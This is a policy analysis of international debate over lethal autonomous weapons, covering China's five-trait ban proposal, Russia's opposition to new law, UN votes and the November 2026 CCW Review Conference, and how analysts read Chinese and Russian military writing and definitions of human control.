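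China proposes to prohibit only weapons that have all five traits. Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament talks, also read the traits as a package in its *CCW Report* when the paper came out. China introduces the list with the words "include but not limited to" and describes weapons with all five traits as "clearly" inhumane, which might leave room to condemn a weapon with only three or four. But if a weapon must have every trait on the list to be banned, adding a sixth would make the ban even narrower.

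### Why critics say the ban is nearly empty

Gerald Mako argues in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) that requiring a weapon to show all five traits at once excludes a wide range of emerging weapons, many of which China is developing. He found the same threshold in China's contributions up to the end of 2025.

China is offering to give up a weapon that it probably would not build anyway, mostly because of how the fourth and fifth traits narrow its proposal. The laws of war already prohibit indiscriminate weapons, so a new ban that applies only to them adds little. Few armies would want a weapon with the fifth trait, because a commander can't plan around a weapon that acquires unexpected abilities. Even Burenok, the retired Russian general who favoured military AI, warned against machines that rewrite their own algorithms.

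The proposal readily allows a human on the loop. People can suspend the version of the munition with the ten-second countdown at any time while the link works, so it meets the part of China's description of an acceptable weapon that concerns suspension, even though nobody approves its attacks. That would still be true if the operator had too many munitions to check. Mako concludes that China's position fits supervision better than human approval of each target.

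He also worries about who would be responsible for mistakes. The laws of war make commanders responsible for telling civilians from soldiers, but China asks only for "appropriate" human involvement in the weapons it would regulate. The less a person did, the harder it is to hold that person responsible. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires China to review the legality of its new weapons. China publishes very little about these reviews, though Mako says much the same of other major powers.

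Some other proposals were less strict than this criticism may suggest. Reaching Critical Will quotes one from the same year that would outlaw lethal weapons "operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command". That wording is an improvement because it drops the requirements about indiscriminate killing and evolution. But an officer ordered the jammed munition's flight and set its limits, so a lawyer could argue that the munition was neither completely outside human control nor outside the chain of command.

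The Chinese delegates disagree that their definition is narrow. *China's position on autonomous weapons*, a forum post, quotes a study whose researchers interviewed delegates. The researchers thought the definition set "an extremely high threshold", but the delegates expected rapid progress to soon produce weapons with no human oversight, especially in advanced countries such as the United States. The delegates may well be right about the progress, but a weapon with no human oversight has only the second and third traits in the definition, plus the first if it is armed. China's ban would still not apply unless the weapon also killed indiscriminately and developed beyond what its makers expected.

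### China's case for regulating the rest

In its paper, China justifies such a permissive limit by arguing that autonomy in one part of an attack does not necessarily make the attack indiscriminate, and that a general prohibition could weaken legitimate defence. A reconnaissance drone, for example, may be very autonomous without hurting anyone. China also wants the experts to make two sensible distinctions, between offensive and defensive weapons, and between weapons aimed at equipment and weapons aimed at people. The first would support the case made by Yuan and his colleagues at the Academy of Military Science, who wanted to give AI command authority over air and missile defence.

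China asks states to train the people who use acceptable weapons and to keep people involved throughout the weapons' life cycle. It lets each country choose the specific measures according to its "national situation". A country could decide that its situation required letting munitions attack when jammed, but it would then have to explain how people could still suspend them.

In October 2024 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said that AI weapons "should remain under human control". A year later the ministry supported negotiating a binding agreement "when the conditions are mature". In China's view, countries must first agree on how to define the weapons and which of them the rules would cover. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) listed China among 40 countries that had called for new law, with the qualification "on use only". A ban on use alone would still allow countries to develop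 and stockpile the weapons.

Defining a weapon before banning it is reasonable, but a government that wanted to delay a treaty indefinitely would also ask for a definition first. Under a consensus rule, China can help decide whether that definition is ever ready.

The expert group has since made that excuse harder to use by agreeing, in early September 2026, on a description of lethal autonomous weapons. The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described such a weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The jammed munition fits that wording, which does not require a weapon to be indiscriminate or to evolve. The group changed the text before adopting it, and the description does not specify what to ban, so China has not abandoned its five traits. But China joined the consensus, and one of its conditions for negotiating is now at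 least partly met.

### Russia's case for existing law

Russia wants no new prohibition. In its 2025 submission, it saw no "convincing reasons" for new restrictions on weapons that use AI, or for adapting international law to them. It considered even voluntary rules on "responsible" use premature. It also objected to dividing weapons into "bad" and "good", which is close to what China proposes. Russia and China therefore disagree on the central question before the expert group, although the popular claim treats them as a pair.

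Russia wrote that the "specific forms and methods" of human control should "remain at the discretion of States", and that states can ensure control "by means other than direct control".

Russia then lists eight such means. They include reliability, limits on the targets and the mission, timely intervention and deactivation, realistic testing, trained personnel, and control over the production and disposal of components. Only intervention and deactivation require someone to be able to communicate with the weapon during its flight. The other seven could apply to a drone with no receiver, and Russia doesn't say that a weapon needs all eight.

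In a later, stricter passage on reducing risks, Russia mentions continuous monitoring by an operator who could end a mission in an emergency. This would put a human on the loop, but Russia presents it as an option for states.

Russia also argues that these weapons can obey the law better than people can. It says they would reduce the harm that results from an operator's errors, his mental or physical state, and his "moral, religious, ethical attitudes". Russia may mean that a soldier who despises the enemy's religion might kill civilians on purpose, while a drone has no such motive. But moral attitudes also lead soldiers to refuse unlawful orders. This passage is one of the few in Russian official texts that present the removal of human judgment as an advantage in itself, whether or not anyone is jamming the link, so it gives the popular claim some support. However, Russia was arguing against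 a ban and had reason to list advantages, and the same text calls human control an important constraint.

Russia also rejects "meaningful human control", the phrase that many other governments and campaigners use, arguing that it has no basis in law and only politicises the discussion. The phrase is vague, but instead of proposing a more precise one, Russia chose to leave the matter to each state.

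Vadim Kozyulin, who also works at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, gave a sympathetic account of Russia's position in Kommersant's *Машинальный ответ* (2026). He said Russia opposes premature bans rather than rules as such, and fears that a treaty about "killer robots" would catch highly automated systems already in service. He compared the proposals to the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013, which he thought governments had adopted hastily and with little practical effect. The concern about existing systems has some basis, because a treaty that required a person to approve every attack would affect missile defences that many armies have used for decades.

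### The wording that disappeared

The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a meeting on 8 September 2026, records the group's chairman saying that the text governments agreed that month requires control and human judgment. Italy's delegate explained that people exercise these "directly or indirectly". This is close to what Russia had asked for. Russia welcomed the report, said that its position had not changed, and repeated that states should decide the form of control.

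Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were missing. Panama regretted the loss of guidance on how to apply human control in practice. Neither named the countries responsible. RBC-Ukraine's *Россия не сняла возражений* (2026) names the United States and Russia, citing the outlet's earlier report that they removed a requirement for a person to check targets identified by AI before a strike. The two delegations reportedly spent about 15 hours amending the text.

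If that is right, it is more informative than most of the speeches. A rule that a person must check each target would come close to requiring a human in the loop, and neither Russia nor the United States was willing to promise this even in a non-binding text. RBC-Ukraine is a Ukrainian outlet with no reason to favour Russia, but it had no obvious reason to blame the United States as well, and the Austrian and Panamanian complaints are consistent with its account.

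China's delegate spoke for less than a minute in that debate. He welcomed the report and hoped for a "mutually acceptable mandate". We can't tell from this whether China would have accepted the missing requirement or was content to let others remove it.

### Two votes in New York

The General Assembly decides by majority, so a country that opposes a resolution cannot rely on another to veto it. On 6 November 2025 the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted on a resolution urging the expert group to complete its work on the elements of an agreement. Mako reports that 156 states voted in favour, the United States and Russia voted against, and China abstained.

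The committee voted on the subject again in October 2026, this time on a call for negotiations. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* gives the result as 163 in favour and 5 against, with 9 abstentions. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. China abstained again, as did Iran and Saudi Arabia. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations called China's position a "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

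The first abstention fits China's stated policy, since in November 2025 the experts had not yet agreed on how to describe the weapons they were discussing. The second fits less well, because they had agreed on a description by then. China may have abstained because it found the description too general or because the scope of a ban was still undecided. It may also have preferred to avoid committing itself, since the resolution would pass anyway.

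### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 for their Seventh Review Conference, which had to decide what would follow the expert group's report. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of that year. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiations. Kommersant reports that they wanted a new protocol within a year.

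Russia blocked the agenda on the first day because it objected to letting observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, take part in the debate. Campaigners suspected that it wanted to avoid criticism of its alleged use of such weapons in Ukraine. Russia had raised the same objection on 7 September, according to that day's transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026). Its delegate said then that the dispute dated from 2022 and 2023 and complained of "accusatory, politicized statements". This explanation is compatible with the campaigners' suspicion.

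The conference ended with a compromise that gives the expert group two more years to develop an agreement and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The conference's president explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that the mandate uses a weaker word than "negotiate" because some delegations had refused to accept that term. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", but conceded in Channel NewsAsia's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* that one could see the glass as half empty.

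Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. According to RBC-Ukraine's summary of a Guardian report, diplomats said the Russians stalled deliberately and the Americans looked for a text everyone could accept. Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also preferred a non-binding agreement. The same account lists China among the countries that supported a new protocol or were open to one. The American delegation said that Xi and Trump had discussed the need for human control of autonomous weapons at a summit of Pacific countries.

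### What a position on a treaty can prove

A government can refuse a treaty and still keep people in control of its weapons. Inspectors can't see a munition's settings from outside, so a government that intended to obey the treaty might reasonably fear that its rivals would cheat. It might also want to protect its missile defences, or dislike having other countries regulate its army. Japan opposed binding rules in November, but few people conclude that it prefers drones that choose their own targets.

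The reverse also holds. Ukraine was among the countries that The Guardian counted as supporting a new protocol or open to one, and its Hornet drones reportedly pick out their own targets. In fact, among the four countries that matter most here, support for a treaty says little about practice:

| Country | Binding rules, November 2026 | Weapons that attack without approval of each target |
|---|---|---|
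| Ukraine | Supportive or open | Reportedly uses them |
| China | Supportive or open, after abstaining in October | Research and sales claims, but no known combat use |
| United States | Opposed | Policy allows them after senior review |
| Russia | Opposed | Has launched drones that nobody could recall, some of which probably chose their targets |

Russia's refusal shows that it wants to remain free to use weapons a treaty might forbid, and its drones in Ukraine are an obvious candidate. The Red Cross, for example, wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to restrict the others. A government with thousands of armed drones and a jamming problem would resist such restrictions even if it regarded autonomy as a second-best answer to jamming. The refusal is therefore evidence that Russia accepts such weapons, but adds little to the claim that it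 prefers them. The wreckage is stronger evidence of acceptance.

China's endorsement of human control is some evidence of restraint, but weaker than it sounds, for the reasons Mako gives. China has said in writing that people must be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time, which is stricter than Russia's wording and arguably stricter than the American directive. If a Chinese swarm completed an attack "with zero signal", as the engineers on state television boasted, other governments could cite that statement against Beijing. But the embarrassment would be a small penalty, and PLA engineers may never have read the paper.

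The next two years of talks could produce details about how governments use these weapons, which would be more useful than votes. In September the United States proposed that governments voluntarily describe how they apply the law to these weapons in practice. Russia had called for exchanges of practical information in its 2025 submission, and China's 2022 paper supports case studies. Other governments could ask all three what their munitions do when the link to the operator fails.

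## Why analysts read the same evidence differently

Neither Beijing nor Moscow has said publicly whether it favours weapons that act without human control at the tactical level, so analysts infer an answer from articles, tenders, displays and wreckage, and they often disagree. In April 2020 Kania found "no clear evidence" that the PLA was more inclined than other militaries to remove people from decisions. Osborn's account of Esper's speech that September opened with concern that China and Russia might take people out of those decisions.

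Analysts may disagree partly because some have access to secret intelligence. Much of the remaining disagreement comes from four judgments they make, often without saying so: how much an officer's article reveals, how to translate it, when a weapon counts as acting without human control, and which army to use for comparison.

### How much an officer's article reveals

In January 2020 Chinese military authors published two companion articles on intelligentized warfare. In the first, on what stays constant, they wrote that people remain central to war. In the second, on what changes, they listed new ways of fighting, such as attrition by autonomous swarms and surprise attacks by autonomous machines that lie in wait until activated. An analyst could quote the second article to support the popular claim that China favours weapons that act without human control at the tactical level, or the first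 to deny it.

In *Chinese Debates on the Military Utility of Artificial Intelligence*, Dahm (2020), a retired US Navy intelligence officer, argues that Chinese military debate follows a signal from the leadership. The 2002 defence white paper said that war was developing towards "informationization". Military writers then debated what this meant, and their arguments eventually formed the basis of doctrine. The 2019 white paper gave a similar signal about intelligentized warfare, and the articles of 2020 are part of the debate that followed.

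Dahm writes that the PLA "is not a hive mind" and that its debates are often contrarian. He considers articles in official media far from authoritative guidance, though he thinks publication implies tacit endorsement. If he is right, an article is better evidence of what the leadership wants discussed than of what it will decide. An earlier debate did become doctrine, so some of these articles may contain the doctrine of the 2030s, but outsiders can't yet tell which.

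A single article should change an analyst's mind very little, as a rough calculation shows. If the PLA had decided to let drones attack without human control, the chance of at least one article a year recommending this might be 95 per cent. If it had decided against this, the chance might still be 80 per cent, because PLA Daily prints both sides. An analyst who initially saw a 50 per cent chance that the PLA had decided to allow such attacks should then raise that estimate to about 54 per cent after reading such an article. A genuine manual with the same recommendation might be fifty times more likely to exist if the PLA had decided to allow the attacks than if it had decided against them, so finding one should raise the analyst's estimate from 50 to 98 per cent.

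Many articles that agree deserve more weight than one. *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, from the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments in Washington, relies on this. It concedes that the writings are "not authoritative" but finds that they have converged on several themes, including the gradual replacement of front-line fighters by autonomous systems. However, the writers were responding to the same white paper, and Dahm notes that they borrow American ideas about faster decisions and parallel attacks. Their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached their views independently.

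CSET argues that high-level plans are poor indicators of how AI develops in practice, and that critics can dismiss Beijing's public statements as "cheap talk". It therefore recommends also reading what officers and defence engineers write. An officer writing for colleagues has less reason than a diplomat to mislead foreigners, but also less power to decide anything. Tenders partly avoid this problem because the army is spending money, though the ones that Probasco and colleagues studied don't specify who approves an attack.

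Even careful analysts sometimes present one author's argument as what the PLA believes. Dahm does so when he responds to foreigners who think the PLA's command is so centralised that a unit or drone cut off from headquarters would either stop or act haphazardly. He writes that the PLA believes it can build command into the design of its systems and into plans made before the war, and cites an August 2019 article on unmanned combat. The distinction matters because the Party may be content with limits set before launch if this is PLA policy, but we know much less about what the Party would accept if it is only one school of thought.

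Analysts of Russia have less need to judge how influential an academic is, because they can examine wrecked weapons. A V2U drone with no modem, for example, is evidence that Russia fields weapons that can operate without human control. Analysts have no comparable wreckage from the PLA, so studies of China depend heavily on articles.

### "Intelligentized" and "autonomous"

Chinese writers use the terms "AI weapons" and "intelligentized weapons" more often than "autonomous weapons". A reader who treats these terms as synonyms will misjudge what many Chinese writers want.

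The Chinese word for "unmanned", *wuren*, literally "without people", means that nobody is on board, so it covers a drone that a pilot steers by radio throughout its flight. *Zizhu*, "autonomous", can describe how a machine flies as well as how it picks a target. *Zhinenghua*, "intelligentized", describes how intelligent a weapon is. Some Chinese researchers speak of a system's "level of intelligence", according to Kania. A weapon can rank high on such a scale and still need a person's permission to attack.

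She quotes a senior missile designer at a Chinese state arms company who expected future cruise missiles to have "a very high level of AI and autonomy". He explained that commanders would be able to control them in real time, fire and forget them, or give them new tasks in flight. The first and last options give people more influence after launch than they have over a simple missile. A reader who applied the American definition of an autonomous weapon to his sentence would notice only the fire-and-forget mode.

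Mistranslation can also cause analysts to miss evidence. The PLA's dictionary says that an "AI weapon" destroys its targets "automatically". Someone who searches Chinese journals only for "autonomous weapons" will miss much of the relevant discussion, and may conclude that the PLA has little interest in machines that attack by themselves.

Sometimes the Chinese government supplies the misleading English itself. In the official English version of the 2019 white paper, war is moving "towards informationized warfare", and intelligent warfare is "on the horizon". In Dahm's translation of the Chinese, informationized warfare is itself evolving, and there are already signs of intelligentized warfare emerging. Readers of the English could imagine a separate era that hasn't begun, whereas the Chinese describes a change already under way in how the PLA expects to fight, though neither version includes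 anything about who approves an attack.

Sales language can also be read in different ways. In November 2019 Esper warned that Chinese manufacturers were selling drones to the Middle East and advertising them as capable of "full autonomy". Kania thinks he may have meant a product from the company Ziyan. A seller may use "full autonomy" for a drone that takes off, flies and lands by itself, but when a defence secretary repeats the phrase in a speech about lethal strikes, it can suggest a drone that attacks without human control.

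### When a weapon is out of the loop

Some analysts call a weapon "out of the loop" when nobody approves each individual attack, while others use the term only when nobody could have stopped the attack. This report uses the second definition, but much of the public debate uses the first.

The US Navy's Phalanx, a gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship, is a good test. Suppose that it is set to fire by itself while a sailor watches with a hand near the switch:

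| Test | Answer | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Did a person approve this attack? | No | Out of the loop |
| Could a person have stopped it? | Yes | On the loop |
| Does it select and engage targets by itself, as in the American directive? | Yes | Autonomous, but supervised |
| Does it have all five traits on China's list? | No | Outside China's proposed ban |
| Did the sailor have time to judge the target? | Probably not | Under human control mainly in name |

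The last test comes from *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2023). It reports that the United States has presented Phalanx and the Aegis air defence system at the UN as models of how people and machines should work together. The paper treats the same kind of weapon as a warning, because operators often have only a veto and little time to use it. Studies of air defence systems found that operators couldn't properly follow how the machine reached its decisions, didn't know enough about the situation, and couldn't question the result.

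People also exercise control earlier, when engineers decide what the weapon should treat as a target. This target profile may be a certain weight, sound or radar signature. Bode and colleagues note that a broader profile misses fewer real targets but typically includes some things that nobody meant to hit. Setting the profile is a real form of control over every later attack, but engineers do it without knowing the circumstances of any particular one. They therefore can't step in when the weapon is about to attack an excavator that fits the profile.

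Any of these tests is defensible if the analyst applies it to every country, but popular accounts often switch tests. They call Phalanx supervised because a sailor can switch it off, yet say a Chinese swarm acts without human control because its single operator doesn't approve each strike. If the operator can recall the swarm, both weapons are on the loop by the intervention test and out of the loop by the approval test. A swarm that hunts vehicles is more dangerous to civilians than a gun that shoots at missiles over the sea, which is a good reason to worry more about the swarm, but this doesn't change the human's role in controlling either weapon.

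Descriptions of a weapon may also leave out the details needed to apply any of the tests. Bode and colleagues write that Chinese loitering munitions such as the CH-901 can reportedly fly autonomously and identify and locate targets. Those steps all come before anyone has to approve an attack, so the description doesn't show whether the weapon needs that approval. By contrast, if a Russian V2U with no receiver chooses its own target, it is out of the loop by either test, so the choice of definition matters less for Russia than for China.

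### Compared with what

Osborn and Kania could agree on every fact about Chinese drones and still reach opposite conclusions, because they judge by different standards. Osborn compares Russia and China with an American rule that requires a human in the loop, but no such rule exists. Kania compares the PLA with other militaries as they are. No great power meets the ideal of a person approving every attack, so an analyst who faults Russia and China for falling short of it would have to fault the United States too.

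Bode and colleagues compared what China, Russia and the United States say at the UN with the weapons they develop, and found the three more alike than the popular claim suggests. The United States told the UN in 2018 that no "fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment" suits every context, which is close to Russia's position. Bode and colleagues, who observed the talks, saw no clear urgency in the Chinese delegation to push for a binding agreement. They concluded that none of the three supports meaningful international regulation. Creutz (2026), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a briefing from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, similarly finds that great powers in general are reluctant to accept regulation because they want to keep their military advantage and status.

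However, similar wording doesn't guarantee similar conduct. On 14 July 2022 Russian missiles hit a residential area in the Ukrainian city of Vinnytsia and killed more than 20 civilians. Russian officials said these "high-precision" weapons had struck a meeting of military officials. Bode and colleagues use this case to argue that Russia doesn't intend to obey the laws of war, whichever weapons it uses. A Russian promise to limit a drone's targets is therefore less credible than the same promise from a government that usually keeps to such limits.

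China is harder to judge in this way because it hasn't fought a war recently. In 2020 Kania found that the PLA had no direct counterpart to the American corps of military lawyers, and that PLA writers discussed the legal and ethical problems of autonomous weapons less than Americans did. She expected the PLA to keep people in or on the loop in the near term, mostly because the technology wasn't good enough, but thought this could change if human involvement became a liability. So in describing China's inclinations, she was not predicting that the PLA would always be as careful as other militaries.

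The evidence is also hard to interpret because governments talk about these weapons to send political messages as well as to describe them. Bächle and Liu (2025), in *Showcasing power, performing responsibility?*, argue that the effects of military AI include the meanings people give it in policy, regulation and political communication. On this view, China uses a film of 96 drones to tell Taiwan and Washington that it is strong, and a paper about human control to tell the UN that it is responsible. The film and the paper may not agree about what the drones do when jammed, because neither was made to explain that.

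American statements can be signals too. The Congressional Research Service's primer has reported that some senior American leaders say the United States may be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its rivals do. This could be a plan, a warning to Beijing or both. Reading statements as signals helps explain why a government makes them, but it can't settle whether they are true, because even a boast on state television may be accurate.

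### The case for assuming the worst, and the case against

Optimism about a secretive state can delay the response to a threat, and an analyst who reports only what is proven will tend to report it late. CSBA cites China's building of artificial islands in the South China Sea and the rapid growth of its nuclear forces. In both cases, it argues, the American military kept what it knew classified and lost years in which it could have organised a response.

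It also seems fair to count a government's secrecy against it. If the PLA required a person to approve every attack, it could publish that rule and reassure everyone.

That argument is weaker than it looks, because an army with a strict rule has reason to hide it. If it announced that its drones hold fire when they lose their link, the enemy would know that jamming could stop them from attacking. A permissive army also has reason to stay silent, since it would face criticism at the UN. We should therefore expect silence from both, and we can infer little from it about which kind of rule an army has.

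Worst-case reasoning is also very hard to refute, because analysts can treat evidence of a Chinese weapon without human control as confirmation and attribute a lack of evidence to secrecy. It can even encourage the development of such weapons, since if each side assumes the worst, it will see the other's precautions as evidence. Kania suggests that the Pentagon's Third Offset Strategy, which was announced in 2014 and relied on robotics, autonomy and AI to preserve the American lead, may have led China to redouble its own efforts. She also finds that Chinese assessments tend to exaggerate American intentions.

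Assuming the worst may be reasonable when planning defences, but it is a bad way to work out what is true, so an analyst who recommends precautions should also tell readers how likely the threat is. CSBA wants the American military to say more in public about the PLA's efforts. That would help sceptics as much as hawks, provided the military published evidence that others could check.

### Where the main analysts stand

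The firmest conclusions below rest on statements at the UN, the PLA's requests to suppliers and known weapons programmes. Conclusions about an army's intentions are mostly cautious, and the main exception relies on officials who published little evidence.

| Analyst | Evidence used | Definition applied | Conclusion and its strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osborn | Statements by American officials | A human is in the loop only if someone approves lethal force | Strong warning about both countries |
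| Kania | Chinese military writing, company claims and displays | Separates in, on and out of the loop | Cautious: no clear evidence that the PLA differs from other militaries |
| Dahm | White papers and official military media | None stated | Moderate: authors keep people dominant but foresee autonomous swarms |
| CSBA | Chinese military theorists | None stated | Moderate: theorists expect machines to replace front-line fighters gradually |
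| Pollpeter and Kerrigan | 52 Chinese articles | "Limited control", without a precise test | Moderate: most authors keep people in command, with no official consensus |
| Wang and colleagues | More than 100 Chinese articles | Absence of continuous oversight | Tentative: the PLA seems to expect battles between swarms |
| Probasco and colleagues | More than 9,000 Chinese requests to suppliers | None needed for their question | Firm on what the PLA asked for, with no finding on who approves attacks |
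| Lieber Institute | China's statements at the UN | Separates supervision from approval of each target | Firm: China's proposed ban would leave out many weapons |
| Puranen and Kukkola | Ten years of Russian and Chinese writing | None stated | Moderate: similar views of weapons, but no shared paradigm |
| Bendett | Russian official statements and journals | Whether a person makes the final decision | Moderate: people stay in the loop for now, perhaps not later |
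| Bondar | Wreckage, film and reports from Ukraine | Whether the machine finds and attacks targets alone | Fairly strong: Russia has "likely" fielded such a system |
| Bode and colleagues | UN statements and weapons programmes of three countries | Whether force is applied without human intervention, and how good any control is | Firm: all three resist regulation, and existing weapons already weaken human control |
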